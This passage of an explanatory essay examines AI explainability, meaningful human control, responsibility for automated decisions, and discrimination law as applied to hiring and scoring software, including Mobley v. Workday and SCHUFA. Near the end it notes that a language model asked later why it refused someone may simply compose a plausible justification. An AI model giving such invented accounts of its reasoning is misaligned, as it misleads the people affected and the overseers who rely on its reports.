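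Several scholars have defended opaque systems. Alex John London argued in 2019, as Buijsman (2026) recounts in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, that medicine has often relied on treatments that worked for reasons nobody understood. If doctors insist on a less accurate system because they can understand it, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have needless tests. Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that a reliable method justifies a belief whether or not anyone can explain the method, and that people can detect discrimination by looking at a system's results. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma count expert knowledge as part of reliability, so by their standard a program that predicts criminality from faces wouldn't be reliable even if it scored well.

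This is a strong reply. It would be perverse to tell a patient that her doctor ignored the better diagnosis because he couldn't explain it. But a record is an average, and April needs to know how accurate the program is for people like her. Suppose 20 of the 400 applicants are Black women, and the program misjudges 12 of them and 48 of the other 380. It judges 340 of the 400 applicants correctly, but only 8 of the 20 Black women. Krishnan's method would reveal this if the company recorded race and sex, thought to combine them, and could tell which judgments were mistaken. With so few people, one year's figures might also be due to chance.

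Buijsman's main answer is that even someone who cares only about results should look beyond the system's accuracy, because a person usually uses its output to make the decision. In one study he describes, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% of the time with help from a system that was right 86% of the time, because they mostly stuck to their first answer when it disagreed. In another study, by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 candidates. Those with a system that was 85% accurate put less time and effort into the task, and did worse, than those with one that was 75% accurate.

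These studies show that a better adviser doesn't always lead to better decisions, but they don't show that people need explanations, since a company could also respond by removing the recruiters. Buijsman admits that if an opaque system still gives the best results after all this, the argument from results provides no reason to reject it. He also admits that showing people which features mattered most to a system has done little to improve their decisions, which counts against Krishnan's suggestion that knowing the features is enough to combine a system's judgment with one's own. Explanations tailored to the task worked better in a few studies.

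His argument about correcting mistakes is stronger. April may accept every fact in her file and still object to the conclusion the company drew from them. If nobody can describe the reasoning to her, she can't argue with it, and the company loses a chance to learn that it was bad.

Buijsman therefore suggests changing what the system does. He describes a system for sepsis that suggests which tests to run and leaves the diagnosis to doctors, who can then use the test results to explain it. At a health insurer, software pays claims that score highly and passes the rest to staff, who assess them without its help. Anyone whose claim is refused can get an explanation from the person who refused it. This arrangement would suit the early stages of hiring, where a program could send strong candidates to interview and leave the others to Herbert. It works less well for the final choice, because giving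 the post to one person means refusing everyone else.

### Taking an expert's word

We rely all the time on people whose reasoning we can't follow. If an engineer says a bridge will hold, a mayor can open it without understanding the calculations. Many philosophers are less comfortable accepting moral conclusions this way. Suppose Herbert's wisest colleague, who has always been right before, tells him that it would be wrong to promote a certain man, and then goes on holiday without saying why. Herbert has good reason to believe her, but if he turns the man down, he can't explain why the promotion would have been wrong.

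Herbert is in the same position with the program. Drawing on Mantel's work, Baum and colleagues suggest that someone with no access to a system's reasons can't act for them. If April would leave within six months, Herbert acts in accordance with that reason when he rejects her, but his own reason is only that a reliable program advised it.

That can be a good reason. A manager who knows that he underrates older applicants does better to follow a fair-minded colleague than to trust his own impressions. But once the colleague is back from holiday, a rejected applicant can ask her about the decision, and she will owe him an answer. If Herbert trusts an opaque program instead, the applicant may have nobody to ask.

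A recommendation to reject April also differs from the engineer's claim about the bridge because it combines predictions about her with a view of how much each one matters, such as that staying for years is worth more than speaking Spanish. A good record can support the predictions, but it can't show that the company ought to weigh them that way, because whoever scored the record had already decided what counted as a good hire.

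### Meaningful human control

Some philosophers have tried to say what it takes for people to control a system, beyond having someone sign off its decisions. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, and in 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed it into a theory with two conditions. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) explains both conditions. Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Tracing requires at least one person to understand what the system can do and appreciate her own responsibility for what it does. The "system" includes the people, rules and surroundings as well as the software.

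The tracing condition requires more than naming someone in advance. After an Uber test car killed the pedestrian Elaine Herzberg in 2018, the safety driver was an obvious candidate for blame. But a safety driver satisfies the condition only if they have suitable training and a real chance to intervene.

Tracking requires the car to slow down when there is reason to, and the reason is that a person might get hurt. The car doesn't need reasons of its own, though on the functional account of machine reasons, a car that did this reliably might count as having them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want the system's responsiveness to be demonstrable and verifiable, and engineers can test it.

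Tracking reasons requires results that are not only correct but would keep conforming to the reasons if circumstances changed. In a case Kozlovski mentions, a program advises against April because of her skin colour, and it later turns out that she had forged her diploma. The advice matches a good reason by coincidence, but the program doesn't track the reasons, because it would have rejected an honest April as well. Kant's shopkeeper, however, might satisfy the condition in a town that protects competition, because her prices would keep responding to what fairness requires even if her motive never changed.

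It is harder to say which reasons a system should track. Herman Veluwenkamp thinks it should track good reasons, whatever its user wants. That seems right when a car's owner wants to drive over a neighbour's flower bed, but less so when a gambling addict tells his car to take him to the casino with his child's college fund. One proposal is to fix in advance which moral questions a system may consider, so a car would refuse to leave the road but wouldn't judge its passenger's destination.

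### When the reasons don't settle it

Kozlovski objects that good reasons often don't favour one option over all the others. He takes Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career has to be better, but they aren't exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would settle the question, and it usually doesn't. An officer deciding how to deal with a mutiny faces the same difficulty. A system could give every consideration a number and add them up, but nothing in the situation would correspond to such precise numbers.

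The objection applies to tracing too. Suppose a system recommends one of two patients for an organ and shows the doctor that his age counted in his favour. The other patient also had good claims, so the doctor still can't say why this one came first.

Kozlovski leaves the solution to later work. The objection counts against the idea that tracking reasons always produces a single answer. But a system can still track reasons by never recommending what they rule out, such as giving the organ to someone whose body would reject it. A person or a published rule can then choose among the remaining options, perhaps by favouring whoever has waited longest. The philosopher Ruth Chang holds that people can settle such choices by committing to one option, which gives them a new reason for it. A hospital does something similar when it adopts a rule for these choices.

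The hospital should worry more that the model might follow a rule nobody chose. Ten doctors would probably settle close cases differently, while one model might settle them all the same way. If it always happened to favour the younger patient, older patients would lose every close case, though no single decision would be wrong.

### Answering without fault

Kiener thinks responsibility gaps are the wrong thing to worry about. On his view, anyone who causes a harm they had a duty to guard against owes an answer for it, as the lorry driver does. He builds on John Gardner's idea that a reason remains even when you can't act on it. If you have reason to take your children to the beach today and can't, you should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. Similarly, the driver can't undo the accident, but he can explain himself to the parents.

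When AI causes harm, many people may meet this condition. Kiener describes a car whose software, designed by Carol, sometimes speeds up when it mistakes a brief gap in fog for clear weather. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. Together, the software and the tyres cause a crash that neither would have caused alone. Carol and Dan both owe the victims an answer, and so may the testers and regulators. Kiener calls this an abundance of responsibility. The victims can't question everyone, and it would be unjust to single out a few people arbitrarily. He suggests that someone should take responsibility, which gives others permission to hold her answerable.

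This seems better than a blank check, because the person who steps forward was already answerable. Deployers are well placed to step forward, since they chose to use the system and usually benefit from it. But while the lorry driver can discharge his duty by saying that he did his best, April's complaint is about a decision. If the company tells her only that it took every care in choosing its program, she still won't know what counted against her.

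In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) treats responsibility as the ability to justify one's conduct to the people it affects. She points out that if nobody understands how a system reached a result, the person supervising it can explain at most the intentions behind its use.

Buddeberg also thinks responsibility extends well beyond the people who built or used a system. She draws on Karl-Otto Apel, who held that we are all jointly responsible for identifying and discussing shared problems, and on Iris Marion Young, who held that everyone who takes part in an unjust structure, or benefits from it, shares responsibility for changing it. Buddeberg applies this to the badly paid workers who label training data, whom most users of AI systems never think about. Shared responsibility is useful for problems that no single company could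 solve, such as a bias common to a whole industry's hiring programs. But it doesn't give April the one person she needs to tell her why she didn't get the job.

### One decision and the policy behind it

A company that uses such a program should be able to answer for both its decision about April and its policy of using the program.

| Question | The decision about April | The policy of using the program |
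|---|---|---|
| What were the grounds? | Which facts about her counted, for or against, and how heavily | What the program predicts, and why that is a good guide to whom to hire |
| Were they good grounds? | That the facts are true and matter for this job | How often the program is right, including about small groups, and how the company knows |
| Who decided? | Who rejected her, and whether that person relied on the program | Who can overrule it, how often they do, and whether they have the time and training |
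| What if it was close? | Whether others had equally good claims, and what tipped the balance | What rule settles close cases, and who chose it |
| What if it was wrong? | How she can object, and who will look again | Who watches for new errors, and what would make the company stop using it |

Those who deploy a system must be able to answer for both its overall policy and its individual decisions, such as April's rejection. Buijsman notes that publishing a system's goals and performance lets people object to the system as a whole, but doesn't help them challenge the reasoning in their own case. Even a good explanation of April's rejection wouldn't reveal that the program had rejected most of the other Black women who applied.

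The company also has to test whether the grounds it gives are the ones the program's advice depended on. If Herbert made the decision himself after reading the file, he can give his own reasons, but the company should still check whether he follows the program's advice nearly every time.

Baum and colleagues allow exceptions where there is no time to consider an explanation, or where little is at stake. A driverless car that has a second to brake can't consult its passenger, and nobody needs to answer for each film that a streaming service recommends. In these cases it may be enough to answer for the policy. Neither exception covers a company with two weeks to fill a post. If it can't find out why its program marks people down, it can still use the program to pick out strong candidates, and have Herbert read the other applications without seeing their scores.

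## How the law treats bad reasons behind acceptable decisions

In most of the United States, an employer may dismiss a worker for a silly reason or for no reason at all, but not because she is a woman. She loses her job either way, so whether the dismissal is lawful depends on the employer's reason. Most law requires only what Kant called legality, meaning conduct that conforms to the law, whatever the motive. Discrimination law is a narrow exception, because it prohibits a few bad reasons without requiring good ones. Public bodies face a stricter rule. They generally need a good reason for a decision, and they must have actually relied on it.

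### When a forbidden ground is one of several

In American law, "disparate treatment" means treating someone worse because of a trait the law protects, such as race or sex. In employment cases, the person who complains has to show that the employer intended this. Employers often act on several grounds at once, so courts have had to decide how much a bad ground matters when a good one would have been enough.

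In 1977 the Supreme Court heard the case of Fred Doyle, a teacher in Mt. Healthy, Ohio. The school board had declined to renew his contract because he had made obscene gestures at pupils and had told a radio station about a memo on how teachers should dress. The Constitution protected his call to the station. The Court held that once Doyle showed that the call was a substantial factor in the decision, the board could avoid liability only by proving that it would have let him go anyway. Without that defense, a poor teacher could protect his job by saying something controversial just before the board decided.

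The Court applied similar reasoning to sex in 1989, in Ann Hopkins's suit against the accounting firm Price Waterhouse for refusing her a partnership. Partners had criticised how she treated staff, which was a lawful ground, but one had also advised her to walk, talk and dress more femininely. The Court held that the firm could escape liability by proving it would have made the same decision without the stereotypes.

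Congress changed this in 1991. An employer now breaks the law if race, colour, religion, sex or national origin was a motivating factor at all. If the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, a court can still declare that it broke the law and make it pay the worker's legal fees, but can't award her damages or the job. This is a sensible compromise, because the employer wronged her by acting on a bad reason, even if the outcome would have been the same without it.

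Other laws, including the federal law on age discrimination, require a but-for cause, meaning something without which the decision would have been different. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Court explained that to find one, you "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". Gerald Bostock lost his job with a Georgia county after he joined a gay softball league. If an employer dismisses a man for being attracted to men but would have kept a woman attracted to men, changing the employee's sex changes the outcome. His sex is therefore a cause, even if the employer thinks the decision was about something else. An outcome can have many but-for causes, so an employer can't avoid liability by pointing to another one.

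Engineers run the law's but-for test when they edit one feature of a case and check whether a model's answer changes. Suppose a hiring program gives applicants points for their qualifications, deducts 3 points from women, and rejects anyone with fewer than 10. Nadia earns 12 points and ends up with 9. If a tester changes only her sex, she passes, so her sex is a but-for cause of her rejection. Joy earns 8 points and ends up with 5. She would have failed as a man too, so a law that required a but-for cause would give her no claim. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 may give her one, since the program did count her sex against her. But a tester who could see only whether the program accepted or rejected Joy would not discover the deduction from her application. Her lawyers would need the scores, or tests on applicants like Nadia.

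They would also need to find someone who intended to treat women differently. That would be easy if a manager wrote the deduction into the program, and it wouldn't matter whether he disliked women. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a Los Angeles pension plan that charged women more because women live longer on average. The generalisation was true, but the plan still treated each woman worse because of her sex. If the program learned the deduction from old hiring records and nobody noticed, it is hard to say whether anyone intended to treat women differently.

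### When the pattern is bad

American law has a second doctrine, disparate impact, that doesn't depend on intention. It comes from a 1971 case against the Duke Power company, which required a high-school diploma and passing scores on general tests for the better jobs at one of its power stations. These requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones, and the company hadn't shown that they were related to how well people did the work. The Supreme Court held the requirements unlawful regardless of what the company had intended.

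A claimant today has to identify a specific practice and show that it causes a significant disparity. The employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is job-related and necessary for the business. Even if the employer proves this, the claimant can win by pointing to an alternative that would serve the business as well with less disparity, if the employer refuses to adopt it. A disparity alone therefore does not decide the case, because the employer can still show that it had a good reason for the practice.

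Good overall results don't excuse a bad practice. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the state gave candidates for promotion a written exam, which 54% of the Black candidates and 80% of the white ones passed. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones, and argued that these final figures showed no discrimination. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four, because the law protects individuals, and the exam might still have unfairly excluded the Black candidates who failed it.

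A company with a hiring model would have to show that its scores predict how well people do the job, not just that they agree with past hiring decisions. It might also struggle to rebut a claim that a less discriminatory alternative was available. If hiring models with equal test scores differ in their biases as much as the language models that D'Amour and colleagues trained, the company might find such an alternative just by training several copies of its model and choosing among them.

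### A criterion without a motive

Under British law, a ground for a decision can be unlawful even if nobody adopted it out of ill will. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a husband and wife, both 61, went to a council swimming pool that was free for people of pensionable age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men. She got in free and he paid 75 pence. The council wanted to help people whose income had probably fallen when they retired, but the House of Lords held by three to two that it had discriminated against the husband because he was a man.

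In *R (on the application of E) v Governing Body of JFS* (2009), the UK Supreme Court considered the admissions policy of JFS, a popular Jewish school. The school gave priority to children whom the Chief Rabbi's office recognised as Jewish, which depended on the mother's descent or an Orthodox conversion, and it turned away a boy whose mother had converted through a non-Orthodox synagogue. A majority held that this was direct racial discrimination, though Lady Hale stressed that nobody was accusing the school of being racist in the everyday sense. Lord Phillips said that the "grounds" of a decision could mean either its motive or the factual criteria applied, and that only the criteria counted.

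He gave the example of a shopkeeper who tells a fat black man that he doesn't serve "people like you". To judge the shopkeeper, we need to know whether he refused because the man was fat or because he was black. If it was because he was black, it doesn't matter why the shopkeeper cares about that. Lady Hale added that someone may choose on the basis of race or sex without realising it.

This notion of a ground is almost the same as the basis of a machine's decision, and it is the notion that fits machines best. A claimant needs to show only which facts about her determined the output. A court sometimes has to explore a shopkeeper's mental processes to find out which fact he acted on, but testers can submit the same application to a program again with one fact changed. However, Eastleigh's criterion was in its published rule, while the criterion that a trained model applies may be unknown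 until someone tests for it.

The British approach can be harsh because, with some exceptions, direct discrimination cannot be justified. Lord Phillips thought this might be a defect in the law, since a school or council may have a good reason to favour a group. The rule also makes biased models awkward to repair. If a company gave every woman 3 extra points to cancel a model's bias against women, it would be applying sex as a criterion, and its good intentions might not be a defence, just as Eastleigh's were not.

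### Proxies

The Eastleigh rule used pensionable age rather than sex, but for people between 60 and 65 it was a perfect proxy, since every woman qualified and no man did. Most proxies are less exact. After losing in the Court of Appeal, JFS adopted a test of religious practice, which included synagogue attendance. Lord Phillips expected this test to favour children who met the old one, but that would be indirect discrimination, which British law permits if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The school might therefore lawfully admit much the same children by choosing them on a different ground.

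It is unclear how closely a proxy must match a protected group before using it counts as direct discrimination. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) considers this question for algorithms under EU law, where direct discrimination generally can't be justified. In 1990 the EU's Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination. Most women aren't pregnant at any given time, so a proxy evidently needn't pick out everyone in the group if it picks out nobody else. On that reasoning, a model that marked down graduates of a women's college would be a borderline case, while one that marked down a postcode with a mixed population would probably fall under indirect discrimination.

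To prove proxy discrimination, a claimant would need evidence that the output depended on a particular feature and evidence of who has that feature. This is hard when a model combines dozens of features that are each weakly correlated with sex. Editing one at a time might not change the output, and a tester who edits them all has to decide which to treat as signs of the person's sex and which as her qualifications.

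### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case about hiring software began in 2023. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform of Workday, a software company, and that every employer rejected him. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected 55 minutes later. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Rita Lin, a federal judge in Northern California, allowed his disparate impact claims to proceed. She thought the number and timing of the rejections, and his allegations about biased training data, made it plausible that the software was rejecting him for something other than his qualifications.

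Workday argued that it only sells software. Judge Lin replied that employers can't escape liability by handing their hiring to someone else, and that Workday could be liable as their agent.

The judge dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination. She accepted that the tools could plausibly have inferred his race from his degree, since Morehouse College is a historically Black college, and his age from his graduation in 1995. But he had alleged at most that Workday knew about its tools' effects, and under American law knowing about an effect isn't the same as intending it. If the software marked him down for his race without anyone intending it, he would have to prove this through the pattern of results, whereas under the British approach he could rely on the criterion the software used.

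That makes disparate impact especially important for machine decisions in the United States, but on 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Justice Department to stop using the theory to enforce civil rights laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so Mobley and others can still sue. The EEOC had filed a brief supporting Mobley, but Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that even before the order it had never brought its own case over AI at work. Private applicants now have to do most of the enforcement themselves, without the agency's power to investigate.

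Mobley's case grew in May 2025, when Judge Lin provisionally allowed other applicants over 40 to join his age claim. According to Akin Gump's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim*, she treated the use of Workday's recommendation system as a single policy that affected them all. Workday objected that federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate impact claims, and according to HR Dive, two federal appeals courts have agreed. The judge rejected the argument and, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, refused in July 2026 to allow an immediate appeal. A higher court could still reverse her.

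In June 2026 she also let one plaintiff add an allegation that hiring software can use signs such as medical leave as proxies for illness. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she ruled only on permission to add the allegation, not on whether the software does this.

The plaintiffs are short of evidence about what the software relies on. In another article, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman and colleagues describe a May 2026 ruling that Workday needn't hand over its bias-testing data. Workday's lawyers had selected the data to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected it. The court also declined to make Workday produce its customers' records on applicants, because Workday had no right to demand them. Some of the outside organisations the plaintiffs had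 subpoenaed had told them to ask Workday.

One argument for this privilege is that companies might test less if their opponents could use the results. But in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), Workday said it rigorously tests its tools to confirm that they don't harm protected groups. It can therefore reassure the public with tests whose results the people suing it can't examine. Workday also said its technology looks only at job qualifications. Even if true, that wouldn't rule out racial discrimination, because a degree from Morehouse is a qualification that also suggests an applicant's race.

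On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them sue on behalf of much larger groups. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports their claim that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' current workforces, and that this could reproduce existing biases. Workday disputes this. According to the plaintiffs, people submitted more than 356 million applications through its recruiting software in 2024.

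Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's response of 10 November. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored or screened the overwhelming majority of the more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. It says the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and didn't analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained didn't include it. It adds that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that hadn't.

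Comparing employers with and without the feature is a good idea, but these statements can't show much either way, because people who join a lawsuit over rejections have mostly been unsuccessful, whichever employers they applied to. It would be more useful to compare how often each group of employers rejected older and younger applicants with similar experience. Judge Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

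### Scoring systems in Europe

Workday's argument that its customers make the decisions would be weaker in Europe. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had led a lender to refuse a woman a loan. With some exceptions, EU data protection law forbids decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect people. SCHUFA said that it only supplied the score and the lender decided. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Applying this test requires evidence about how lenders use the score, such as how often they depart from it, rather than about what the score is based on. The same law entitles people to an explanation, and the Court said in 2025 that it might be enough to tell them how far different personal data would have changed the result.

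In 2018, Finland's discrimination tribunal considered the case of a man whom a lender had refused credit because of a score based on statistics about people of his age, sex, mother tongue and place of residence. The tribunal found that he would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker, and forbade the lender to use the method. It didn't matter that men and Finnish speakers defaulted more often on average, just as it hadn't mattered in Los Angeles that women lived longer.

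Regulators have also penalized the use of bad grounds in government systems. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million over its handling of childcare benefits. It found, among other things, that a program for flagging risky applications had used whether the applicant was Dutch as an indicator of risk. Checking an application is acceptable in itself, but an official needs an acceptable ground for choosing whom to check.

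### The grounds a public body relied on

The law usually allows an employer to reject someone for a foolish reason if the reason is lawful, but a US federal agency can't defend a badly reasoned decision by offering a better reason in court. The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from profiting on shares they bought while the company was reorganising. It relied on what it took to be established rules about fiduciaries, people who must act in others' interests. The Supreme Court found that those rules didn't forbid the purchases and sent the case back, even though the Commission might have had other grounds. The Commission then reached the same result based on its own experience and the purposes of the statute, and the Court upheld that decision in 1947.

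Sending the case back was justified even though the managers still lost four years later, because Congress had given the decision to the Commission. If judges could supply a ground that the Commission had never considered, they would be making the decision themselves.

An agency's stated reason must also be genuine. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the government wanted to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census and said that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Supreme Court held that the law allowed the question and that the evidence could support asking it. But the record showed that the Commerce Secretary had wanted the question from early in his term and that his staff had looked for a department to request it. The Court concluded that the official reason was contrived and sent the decision back, and the census went ahead without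 the question.

Suppose a federal agency's program refuses a woman a benefit because of her postcode. When she appeals, the agency's lawyers find that she had also missed an interview, which would have allowed officials to refuse her but didn't require them to. Under *Chenery*, the agency can't defend the refusal by citing the missed interview. It would have to show what the program based the refusal on, so it should keep the version of the program it used and the input data. Running an explanation tool on that version later could provide legitimate evidence of the original ground. If the program is a language model, asking it months later why it refused her would be much more like asking the lawyers, since it may just compose a good justification.

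If the officials had sincerely believed that the program based its decisions on income, their explanation would be false but not a pretext. A court could still overturn the refusal, because courts also reject agency decisions whose explanations run counter to the evidence. To prove pretext, the claimant would need evidence about the officials. If they tried five models, chose one because it refused the most claims and said they had chosen it for its accuracy, their emails might reveal this, but tests on the model wouldn't.
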